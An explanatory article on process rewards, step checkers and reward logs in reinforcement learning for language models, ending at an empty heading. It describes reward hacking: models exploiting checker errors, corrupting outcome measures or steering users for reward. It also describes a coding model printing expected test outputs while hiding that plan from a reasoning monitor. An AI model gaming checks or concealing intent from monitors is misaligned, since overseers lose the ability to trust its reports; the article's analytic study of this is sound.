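# Process rewards and reward logs as evidence: what a step-level score shows about the step

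## What are process rewards, step checkers and reward logs?

A process reward is a score that a language model receives during training for a single step of its work, whereas an outcome reward is a score for the final result. Developers use process rewards mostly where a model works through many steps before it answers, as in mathematics and programming. Supporters hold that process rewards make reasoning safer and easier to inspect. A person, a program or another model examines each step and scores it, and the training software stores the scores in a reward log. Developers use the log to plot the progress of a training run and may later base claims about the finished model on it.

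### The training loop

Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. This model is called the *policy*, and each of its complete attempts at a task is a *rollout*. Training runs in a loop. The policy produces a batch of rollouts, a checker examines them, the software turns the results into rewards, and an update adjusts the policy's parameters to make text like the better-rewarded rollouts more probable. The next round starts from the changed policy. For its mathematical model *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek ran such a loop on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each.

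In many current systems, a program computes the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes how the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs generated code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Suppose the task is this: a school buys 12 boxes of 15 notebooks at £2 a notebook, keeps 36 for the office and shares the rest equally among 9 classes. What did each class's share cost? The policy writes four steps:

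1. 12 × 15 = 180
2. 180 − 36 = 144
3. 144 ÷ 9 = 16
4. 16 × 2 = 32

With an outcome reward, the checker compares 32 with the answer key and gives the whole rollout a 1. A rollout that reached 32 through two errors that cancel out would also get a 1. Whether the checker made a mistake in that case depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a reward for a correct answer reached through flawed steps is wrongly granted.

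A process reward instead scores each of the four lines. *Process supervision* is training that is supposed to judge each step on its own merits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a process reward as concerning why the model reached a decision, and an outcome reward as concerning only whether the decision was right.

A *step checker* is whatever is meant to evaluate a step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the main kinds. For a dataset called PRM800K, people checked every step in chains of reasoning. Formal verification software can label steps automatically where the reasoning is formal enough. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers often use labelled steps to train a *process reward model* (PRM), which then scores new steps. Some PRMs output a number between 0 and 1 directly, while others first write a critique of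 the step and derive the score from that.

A checker can give credit to a wrong step, which is a *false positive*, or deny it to a correct step, which is a *false negative*. Gupta and Joshi give examples of both from checkers of whole answers. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and researchers have got language-model judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon. The second mistake is more worrying because a policy that triggers it by chance can learn to do so again for reward. Such a mistake is called an *exploitable error*.

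### From rewards to advantages

The update does not use rewards raw. It needs to know whether a rollout did better or worse than expected, and the number that expresses this is the *advantage*. Older methods trained a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same task G times, and the average reward of that group serves as the expectation. With $r_i$ as the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is

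$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. If four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes the first more probable and the rest less so. If all four earn the same reward, nothing distinguishes them and the group teaches the policy nothing. Since everything depends on the comparison with siblings, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per task than they would use with other methods.

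Outcome rewards give every step of a rollout the same advantage, so they reinforce a clumsy or mistaken line in a successful rollout as much as the line that solved the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to fix this.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards. A PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group, and the software normalises each score with the same formula, using the mean and standard deviation of all the step scores in the group. The advantage at any point in a rollout is the sum of the normalised scores for the current step and all later ones. The score of step 3 therefore also affects steps 1 and 2, on the reasoning that earlier steps prepare for later ones.

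### Four steps and four ones

Return to the notebooks. The log for the rollout contains four scores: 1, 1, 1, 1. Here is what happened behind them.

| Step | The policy's text | The check | Checker's result | Number used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 180 | completed | correct | 1 |
| 2 | 180 − 36 = 144 | completed | correct | 1 |
| 3 | 144 ÷ 9 = 16 | timed out | none | 1 |
| 4 | 16 × 2 = 32 | completed | correct | 1 |

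The check of step 3 ran out of time. The training software still needed a number, so it filled in 1, the *default reward* its designers had set for when the checker returns no result.

Three completed checks and a timeout produced the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, and four completed checks would have produced the same scores. No statistic computed from these scores can distinguish the two cases, because the software discarded the difference before it wrote the log. A longer log wouldn't help if it held only scores.

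Step 3 happens to be correct. But suppose the policy had written 144 ÷ 9 = 18 in step 3 and then 18 × 2 = 36 in step 4. A checker that examines only the arithmetic of each line would pass step 4, because the multiplication is correct. The timeout would again put a 1 beside step 3, so the log would show the same four ones even though the answer was wrong.

The default also affects the advantages, including those of other steps. In a group of two rollouts, the one above and another whose completed checks gave 1, 1, 0, 0, the process version of GRPO gives step 3 of the first rollout an advantage of about +1.15. With a default of 0, that advantage would have been about −0.52, and the update would have discouraged the step instead of reinforcing it. Step 1 would have dropped from +2.31 to +1.03, although the checker passed it in either case. The first step of the other rollout would have moved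 from −2.31 to −1.03, even though all of that rollout's checks completed.

### Verdict, step credit and reward record

"The reward" can mean three different things. The *verdict* is what the step checker concluded about the step, before any conversion to a number. The *step credit* is the number that reaches the training update for the step, whether or not there was a verdict. The *reward record* is the stored entry for that reward, and the reward log is the collection of these entries. In the example, step 3 has no verdict, a step credit of 1, and a reward record that consists of the digit 1. *Execution coverage* is the share of credited steps on which the checker actually ran. It is 75 per cent in the example, although the average step credit is 1, the maximum.

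Some systems keep check results, rewards and logs separate. *Anchor* (2026) describes a way to grade AI agents that carry out tasks in business software. Each check returns PASS, FAIL or NA, and only PASS and FAIL enter the reward formula. A script then computes the reward and writes several files, including a table with the status of every rule, a log of the checking program's execution, and a file containing only the final reward. *Anchor* grades the end state of the software and ignores the steps, but the same separation would work for step rewards. Someone who received only the final reward file would not have the status of each rule or the execution log.

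Standard tools do not require developers to record this much. The company Hugging Face maintains a widely used open-source library for training language models. *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for the library's version of GRPO, lists the reward metrics that the software records: averages, standard deviations, and the share of samples whose group shows no variation in reward. None of these is a count of completed checks. The developer who writes the reward function can choose to add columns to the log and to have the function return None, an explicit "no value" that the trainer leaves out of the calculation.

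Real code has used a default of 1. In *Fix accuracy reward for math*, a proposed change to a shared code base, the developer lewtun (2025) reported that a reward function for mathematics returned 1 whenever it could not parse the reference answer and so had nothing to compare. The change replaced the 1 with None, partly to stop "spurious reward curves" that started high only because reference answers were unreadable. The same code appears in an earlier-numbered proposal by agulati18, *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*. It printed a warning that parsing had failed and then added 1.0 to the list of rewards, so the warning was separate from the reward. agulati18 suggested using 0.5 as a neutral value instead. Another user doubted that 0.5 was neutral and preferred to skip such examples, but agulati18 replied that skipping them would make the model look better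 than it was if the unreadable cases were also the hard ones. Both concerns seem fair, though a 0.5 would at least have been noticeable in a list of ones and zeros, if not in an average.

These were outcome rewards, but the same problem can affect step rewards. All rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same question and share the same reference answer. If the software cannot read that answer, every rollout gets the default reward, and by the formula above, adding a constant to the whole group leaves the advantages unchanged. The false rewards may therefore have had little effect on what the policy learned, although lewtun did expect the fix to make training steadier. They still inflated the reward curve, so rewards that are tolerable for training can be misleading when cited as evidence.

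A pipeline *fails open* if it grants credit when a check does not complete, and *fails closed* if it withholds credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a pipeline that fails closed. Its checker has 30 or 90 seconds to verify a program, depending on the programming language, and the system reports a timeout to the model as a failure to verify. This prevents unearned credit, but a bare 0 is as ambiguous as a bare 1 from a pipeline that fails open, because the program may have failed the check or the check may not have finished.

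Other designs distinguish a missing check from a score of zero. *FC-SWE* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, marks an attempt that never ran with the symbol ⊥ instead of giving it a reward of zero. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on a coding model in commercial use, labels faults in the test environment and removes the affected samples before training instead of scoring them as zeros. It reports that 6.9 per cent of the instances in one task collection were invalid, so the problem is not always rare.

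### Reward logs as evidence

A gap like the one at step 3 is an engineering problem as long as the reward log is used only within the training run. Once someone cites the log to people outside, it needs *provenance*, a record of where each reward came from. This record includes which step was sent to a checker, which checker was used, what input it received and what result it returned. For step 3, an accurate record would say that the checker timed out and the software supplied the 1.

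Such citations can appear in a *training report*, a developer's published account of how it trained a model, such as a technical report or the system card that accompanies a release. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, gives the GRPO formula and lists the domains from which the training prompts came. A formula like this shows how training uses rewards, but the developer has to explain separately how those rewards were produced.

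Reward logs can also be used in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. If one premise is that training rewarded only sound reasoning steps, the reward log is the obvious evidence for it, and a reader would have to know about timeouts and defaults to judge how strong that evidence is.

Even a reward log with no gaps may not show that a model improved at the intended task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run with an estimated 199,662 calls to a program verifier. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 at the final checkpoint, but the paper cautions that the curve measures optimisation of the verifier pipeline, "not necessarily semantic progress on the original tasks".

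A reward of 1 is evidence that a step is sound only if the 1 would have been less likely had the step been unsound. Step 3 of the notebook problem would have received a 1 whatever the policy had written there, so that 1 isn't evidence that the step is sound, but a reader can't tell this from the log.

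## What safety advantages are claimed for process supervision, and what do they assume?

Early supporters of process supervision wanted it for safety as well as better answers. Ought, a research organisation then working on automated literature review, made their case most fully in *The spectrum* (2022). Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI later tested parts of that case on mathematics problems.

### The original claims

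Ought compared two ways to train an AI business adviser. The first uses business returns, so the adviser learns to favour trades, hires and product launches that turn out well. The second trains it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good before anyone knows the result. An adviser trained on returns has an incentive to raise the measured return by any means that works, including corrupting the measurement. Ought expected capable systems to corrupt it eventually, and described process supervision as "safety by construction" because it doesn't need the outcome measure. Process supervision would also work for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where outcomes arrive too late to train on.

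Under Ought's demanding conditions, people would have to understand each component's role, have an argument for why the component will fill that role, and limit how much computation happens out of sight between the readable parts. Ought worried that designers would face pressure not to meet these conditions, because they can nearly always improve a single overall score by training all the components together, which makes the components lose their separate meanings.

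*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact version of the argument about incentives. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not reinforce the steering.

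This works only if the credit for a step stays with that step. It did in the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, because the policy proposed 96 versions of the next step, a PRM picked the best, and the process repeated from there. By contrast, in the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, the advantage of a step includes the scores of all later steps. A step that made the checker more lenient later on would earn credit for doing so, which would restore the incentive to tamper.

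Uesato and colleagues also measured how often models reach right answers by wrong reasoning. On school mathematics problems, a model that learned only from final answers got 23.5 per cent wrong, against 22.3 per cent for a model that imitated solutions written by people. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8 per cent of the first model's and 11.4 per cent of the second's. One solution found the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The estimates are noisy, and their ranges overlap depending on whether one rater or both had to object.

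Step labels themselves made less difference than these figures suggest. When Uesato and colleagues trained the imitating model further against a reward model, the share of correct answers that contained a faulty step fell to 3.8 per cent if the reward model had learned from human step labels, and to 3.4 per cent if it had learned only from final answers. The second reward model seems to have learned to recognise good steps anyway. Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics may be unusual here, since wrong steps in a calculation rarely produce the right result.

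*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer advantage for step labels. A model built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The PRM's choice had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote among the solutions. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment that used identical sets, with labels from the large PRM instead of humans, also favoured step labels.

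Lightman and colleagues used reward models to select answers and measured how often those answers were right, but never used either model to train the one that wrote the solutions. Their safety claims are therefore arguments that the experiment did not test. They called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) explains that the reward is direct "since each step in the process receives precise supervision". It also argues that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, because it encourages the model to follow a process people approve of. OpenAI reported a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better instead of worse, but cautioned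 that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

### Five premises

The claim that each step receives precise supervision contains several assumptions. Written out, the safety argument needs these premises:

1. A checker evaluated every step that received credit.
2. Its verdicts tracked the property in question, whether that is correctness or human endorsement.
3. The checker saw everything it needed in order to judge the step.
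4. The policy could not influence the verdict except by writing a better step.
5. The written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Together, the first four assumptions support the conclusion that training rewarded steps for being correct, or for being what people endorse. That conclusion is about the text, and it applies to how the model reasons only if the fifth assumption also holds.

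If some credited steps went unchecked, as in the notebook example, then not every step received supervision, however good the completed checks were. We can then claim supervision only for the steps that somebody or something checked, and only if we know which steps those were. Lightman and colleagues took care over this. They collected 1,085,590 step labels and trained on about 800,000, after removing the quality-control labels and any from tasks that a labeller was unable to complete.

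A step's label may also reflect whether people endorse the step rather than whether it is correct. Under the labelling rules for PRM800K, a step counted as negative unless it contained only calculations that a labeller could verify easily, so a correct step that packed too much into one line could get the same label as a mistake. This rule is sensible if the goal is readable solutions. A log of such labels supports the claim that training rewarded steps people endorse, but an auditor who wants to know how many steps were correct would need other evidence.

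A checker can also pass a wrong step if it sees too little of the problem. In the notebook problem, suppose the policy misreads the question and subtracts the 9 classes instead of the 36 notebooks for the office, writing 180 − 9 = 171. A checker that receives only this line will pass it because the subtraction is right. The pass shows that the arithmetic was sound, but not that the step was correct as a step towards the answer. The labellers in both experiments were unusually well informed. Those who worked for Uesato and colleagues had a full reference solution, and those who worked for Lightman and colleagues had the correct final answer. Nobody will have either for the forecasting and policy questions that Ought hoped to tackle.

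If a model can influence the score its steps receive, a high score may show only that the step persuaded the checker. Process supervision then loses its main advantage over outcome supervision, because a model that games the evaluation of its steps is no safer than one that games the evaluation of its results. The judge that approved a single colon as an answer would be just as easy to fool when scoring individual steps.

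Finally, the written steps may not be how the model got its answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that most of the reasoning takes place in the network's internal activations, and that the written version need not represent it, especially where a model might have reason to deceive. How much this matters depends on the claim. When a model writes a worked solution for a student, the steps only need to be correct. But a developer can't infer from a model's written reasoning that it has no hidden aims unless the writing reflects how the model actually reasoned.

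A reward can be good enough to train on even when several premises are false. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers to the main phase if they agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time on a screening test, and the resulting process reward model still chose better solutions than the methods it was compared with. Training can tolerate some wrong labels because it averages over many, but a single exception makes a claim about every credited step false.

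### What happens between the steps

Critics have objected that the distinction between process and outcome is unclear, because a readable step is itself the outcome of a process that nobody sees. For example, a developer might ask a model to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The model thinks for five hours, then prints its first step, which is to list the existing designs and what their parts cost. The reviewer can judge whether that is a reasonable way to begin, but can't see what else the model considered in those five hours. The developer intends to reward sensible steps, but has to hope that nothing else is going on in the unseen reasoning.

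Ought's proposal already contains one reply, which is to limit how much a model can do between one readable step and the next, so that it has little room to scheme. The critics accept this but doubt that such a model could do much useful work, because difficult problems take a lot of exploration that is hard to put into words.

Other defenders accept the hidden thinking and aim for a narrower benefit. They would have the model think without access to the internet or to people, then propose a step. Reviewers grade a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each grade adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal, and nothing that happens after a step is carried out feeds back into training. This approach is now called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". A model that gained money or influence through one of its actions would receive no reward for it,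 so training would not strengthen the habit. Even critics of process supervision accept that this would probably work.

Process supervision still leaves reviewers open to being misled. Training would reward proposals that look better than they are, and over time it might also reward misleading explanations. Defenders reply that a model skilled at impressing reviewers is far less dangerous than one that has learned to seize resources, and that seems right. But this skill would be a serious problem for anyone using the grades as evidence, because the grades would keep rising while becoming a less reliable measure of how good the proposals are.

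The two sides also disagree about what goals such a model would acquire. To predict what a reviewer will approve, a model has to anticipate the consequences of its proposals, much as the reviewer does. Critics fear that it could come to care about those consequences for its own reasons, pass every review, and act on its preferences once it had the chance. Defenders think this is noticeably less likely than trouble from a model that was directly rewarded for unintended results during training. Step scores can't settle the question, because a model with hidden long-term goals could earn the same scores as one without them.

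Reviewing each step can also take a lot of work. Suppose a model that is designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. To tell whether this is an excellent idea or one of the many that sound as good but lead nowhere, the reviewer would have to know most of what the model has learned about the project. A thorough review could take nearly as much work as redoing the task, while a quick one would leave the reviewer without enough information to judge the step. AI assistants could help, but someone would have to check whether their advice was reliable.

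The critics' pessimism about the alignment tax contrasts sharply with the negative tax that OpenAI reported. The two are compatible, though, because OpenAI's labellers judged short mathematical solutions and could see the answers. The critics accept that the tax may be zero or negative for present systems, and their pessimism depends on particular assumptions about how more capable systems will work.

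### Does learning need step rewards?

Lightman and colleagues attributed the PRM's success to more precise feedback: a step label shows where a solution went wrong, whereas an outcome label shows only that it did. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, questioned whether this makes learning fundamentally easier. They started from a fixed set $D$ of rollouts, each with $H$ steps. The learner knows only the total reward $R$ of each rollout, which is the sum of the true rewards for its steps. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it chooses the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the known totals:

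$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R) \in D} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$ and $a_h$ is the action the policy takes there. Jia and colleagues then asked how well $\hat r$ predicts the average total reward of some other policy. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error is at most of the order of

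$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

The number $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any combination of situation and action more often than the old one did. The error shrinks as the number of rollouts $|D|$ grows and increases only moderately with the number of steps.

Two problems could have made the result much worse. Earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole rollouts under the two policies, and that ratio can grow exponentially with length. Errors in individual steps can also cancel, so that a total looks right when its parts are wrong. The proof avoids these problems by looking at situations that many rollouts pass through. What happens after such a situation does not depend on how the rollout got there, so if the errors before it varied widely, the errors in the totals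 would vary too. If the totals are accurate, then, the errors on either side of a shared situation vary little.

Jia and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$. The result applies less well to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The situation at each point is everything the model has written so far, so two rollouts don't return to the same situation after they diverge. Jia and colleagues note, in discussing a related training method, that coverage of situations then amounts to coverage of whole rollouts, the demanding condition they had hoped to avoid.

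They also assumed a fixed set of data, while a method like GRPO collects new rollouts during training. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when coverage is good, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with $d$, the dimension of the reward function. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for that problem.

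The definition of the outcome matters more for the safety argument. In the theorem, the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards, so a wrong step lowers it. A final-answer check, however, gives full marks to a solution in which two errors cancel. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that final-answer checks will teach a model to reason soundly, and it is consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding of faulty steps behind correct answers.

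The method of Jia and colleagues also produces step rewards without a step checker. Once the learner has $\hat r$, it uses this function to assign a reward to every step of further rollouts. Suppose $\hat r$ is 0.2 too high for every first step and 0.2 too low for every second step. All the totals are still correct, so the learner cannot use the data to rule this function out if it is among the candidates, and a policy trained on it does as well as one trained on the true rewards. But the scores for the first two steps are wrong in every rollout, and the execution coverage is zero.

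Jia and colleagues also examined step rewards that developers estimate by running a policy many times from a given point and recording how often it succeeds. If the reward is the change in expected success that a step brings about, the best policy stays the same. If the reward is the expected success itself, training can go wrong. In their counterexample, the policy that looks best under this reward falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward. Even the change in expected success measures whether a step helped a particular policy succeed, not whether the step is correct.

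If outcome labels can teach a model as efficiently as step labels in some settings, then the developer's main remaining reason to check steps there is to learn about the steps themselves. This makes a missing or faulty check a more serious problem, because it leaves the developer with missing or wrong information about the step.

### Rewarding reasoning that people also monitor

In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, the reasoning was part of the answer: the model wrote out a solution line by line, ending with the result. Many current models reason at length in private before writing a separate answer. Developers read the private reasoning, or have another model read it, for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's 2023 argument would make this reasoning the natural place to apply process supervision. Developers now try to keep it away from the graders instead, although both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed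 that they graded some of it by accident.

For example, suppose a coding model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests. Given a task it cannot solve, it writes in its reasoning that it will look up the expected outputs and print them. The developer adds a checker that reads the reasoning and penalises such plans. The model can now avoid the penalty by giving up the trick or by using it without mentioning it. Only the unmentioned trick also passes the tests, so training will favour it if the model ever produces it.

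Penalizing suspicious text in a model's reasoning makes the absence of such text less reassuring to people who read the reasoning to find out what the model intends. Without the penalty, a model that planned to cheat would often have had no reason to conceal it. The size of the effect probably depends on the task. A model may need written notes to carry out a complicated plan, in which case it can't easily leave the plan out. The worry also doesn't apply in the same way to a proof or a worked solution, where readers want correct steps whether or not they match the network's internal computation.

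More thorough checking doesn't solve this. Even a checker that reads every line without timing out (100 per cent execution coverage) and correctly flags every suspicious sentence puts pressure on every line the model writes. A reader might then learn less from the written steps about how the model reached its answer than before grading began.

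## What does a step's score assert when the checker works as designed?

A high score shows that a step is correct only if the score measures correctness, and several common scoring methods measure something else.

Suppose the policy makes a slip in the notebook problem and then notices it:

1. 12 × 15 = 180
2. 180 − 36 = 134
3. 134 + 36 is only 170, so the last result should be 144, and 144 ÷ 9 = 16
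4. 16 × 2 = 32

Suppose a solution reaches the right final answer, but step 2 is wrong. Depending on the scoring method, that step can get the lowest possible score or the highest, even if every check works as designed.

### Labels from people

Human labellers read the problem and the solution and choose from a short list of labels, so a single human label can't be a fractional score such as 0.9. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues used "positive" for steps that were correct and reasonable, "negative" for steps that were incorrect or unreasonable, and "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that was technically valid. They deliberately put off deciding whether neutral steps should count as good or bad. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which reuses the dataset, treats neutral steps as free of errors but not optimal. A step that a labeller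 found subtly misleading can therefore become an example of error-free reasoning in another project's training data.

Uesato and colleagues' labels describe the whole solution up to a given point. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning that the step contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. In the example, this makes steps 2, 3 and 4 incorrect, even though step 3 repairs the slip. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only on labels up to the first incorrect step, so steps 3 and 4 would have no label. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also look only for the first error, because it can be unclear what makes a step correct once an earlier one is wrong.

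These conventions are all sensible, but they give different shares of correct steps in the example: 25 per cent under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, 50 per cent if we count only the steps up to the first error, and 75 per cent if we judge each line by itself. A report that "most rewarded steps were correct" means little unless we know which convention it used.

Human annotators also make mistakes and disagree. Uesato and colleagues had a fifth of their solutions labelled twice. They then removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which together made up about 20 per cent of the data.

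Gupta and Joshi report that about 20 per cent of PRM800K labels are wrong, citing a paper that took the figure from a comment in the dataset's GitHub issue tracker. Anyone who wants to use it as an error rate should first find out how the commenter arrived at it.

### Labels from continuations

A cheaper method needs no human judgement of the steps. It relies on the kind of estimate that Jia and colleagues analysed, based on how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the results into a label. If $c_k$ is 1 when continuation $k$ reaches the correct answer and 0 when it does not, the labels for step $t$ after $K$ continuations are

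$$\hat y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_k c_k$$

A soft label of 0.9 means nine out of ten continuations succeeded. The hard label is 1 if at least one did. If nine out of ten continuations from the wrong step "180 − 36 = 134" correct the error and succeed, the step gets a soft label of 0.9 and a hard label of 1. Both labels accurately describe where the continuations ended up.

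A step's label depends on which model writes the continuations. A model that is good at correcting mistakes raises the labels of wrong steps, while a weak model lowers the labels of correct steps by making mistakes later. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in these labels to imperfections in the model that completes the solutions.

Hard labels can often count a wrong step as correct. Suppose each continuation from a wrong step has a 30 per cent chance of recovering. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one recovers, and the step counts as correct, is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent. On a very hard problem, hard labels can also count a correct step as incorrect. If each continuation from a correct step has only a 5 per cent chance of success, all eight will fail about 66 per cent of the time.

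Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They used seven models to write the continuations, and the two sets of labels agreed on 61 to 67 per cent of steps. Larger models didn't reliably produce better agreement. The model with 32 billion parameters reached 63 per cent, while one with 1.5 billion reached 66. The comparison treats the human labels as correct, so some of the disagreements may be human errors.

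They then had a language model look for continuations that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to between 67 and 71 per cent. This deals with cases like step 2 of the example, but it can't fix the score of a correct step whose continuations all fail for other reasons.

Continuations can also measure progress, by comparing the success rate after a step with the rate before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels a step positive or negative by its relative progress. If there is no earlier rate, or that rate is zero, the step needs a success rate of at least 0.5 to be labelled positive. Human reviewers checked 450 of these labels and changed 46, about 10 per cent. This looks much better than the results of Xie and colleagues, but the tasks differ, and the reviewers were correcting existing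 labels, which probably leads to fewer disagreements than labelling from scratch.

### Scores from trained models

A *discriminative PRM* reads the problem and the solution up to the current step and outputs a number. Zheng and colleagues write this as

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes $r_t$ towards the labels. A score of 0.9 is therefore a prediction about the label. After training on human labels, it means roughly "a labeller would probably accept this step", and after training on soft continuation labels, "about nine in ten continuations would succeed". An accurate PRM of the first sort would score step 2 of the example near 0, and an accurate PRM of the second sort would score it near 0.9. Gadetsky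 and colleagues point out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both.

The literature can be confusing about which kind of PRM a given model is. Math-Shepherd, a widely used PRM, learned from estimates of whether a step can lead to the right answer, as Xie and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues describe, so a high score from it is mainly a forecast of success. Zheng and colleagues incorrectly write that it learned from steps checked with symbolic tools and consistency tests.

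Some PRMs are trained on comparisons instead of labels. The network is given two candidate steps, $u$ and $v$, and learns to predict the better one from the difference $f_\theta(u) - f_\theta(v)$. Adding 5 to every output would leave all the differences unchanged, so training doesn't determine what a single output means. Such a PRM can rank steps well, but an output converted to 0.9 can't be read as a 90 per cent probability.

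The method of combining step scores also affects the score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step was correct. With this method, four steps at 0.9 give a solution score of 0.66, and ten give 0.35. Averaging would give 0.9 in both cases.

*Generative judges* first write a critique of the step and then give a verdict. Zheng and colleagues explain that many systems take the score from the probabilities the judge assigns to the words "yes" and "no". If $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the network's raw outputs for the two words, the score is

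$$r_t = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

A score of 0.9 means that "yes" was nine times as probable as "no" at that point in the text. Reading it as a 90% chance that the judge is right would require checking that about 90% of steps with this score are correct.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) tested general reasoning models as judges of mathematical solutions and found that changing a few words of the instruction could move their accuracy score by 3 to 4 points out of 100. Some judges tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. How well judges agree with people also depends on the task. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions using searches, a language model labelled the steps. When the researchers labelled 50 attempts by the same criteria, they agreed with its labels on 84 per cent of the steps.

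Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without labels or answer keys. They insert a plus sign after each step assumed to be correct and a minus sign after the assumed first error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. The PRM learns to pick the error positions that make the signs most probable. It beat the same language model used directly as a judge by up to 15 percentage points at locating first errors. Its scores still reflect what is probable under one language model, and the method needed a correction because that model sometimes gave very high probabilities when every solution in a batch was assigned the same error position, regardless of where the errors were.

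### Checks by fixed rules

A program can check a step if someone has written down exactly what makes it acceptable. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, call such a checker a Verifiable Process Reward Model, although it is a set of fixed rules rather than a learned model. They used it to train models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, meaning whether the way researchers ran a study could have distorted its results. Official guidelines break this assessment into criteria and decision paths, so a program can test whether the intermediate decisions follow them. The trained models scored up to 20 per cent higher than the best existing models, and 6.5 per cent higher than models trained with rule-based checks of only the final result.

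A rule check normally returns a pass or a fail. A score of 0.9 could only be a summary, such as nine out of ten rules passing, and the failed rule might be trivial or decisive. In the example, a program that recalculates each line marks step 2 as a fail because 180 − 36 is not 134.

The same input always gets the same result, so outsiders can repeat the check, which they can't do with a human labeller's judgement. But a pass shows only that the step satisfies the rule. For example, a rule might check that a "high risk" rating follows from the model's answers to the guideline's questions, but not whether those answers fit the study. Formal proofs have the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi note that proof-checking software can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to solve.

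### Step rewards from outcomes

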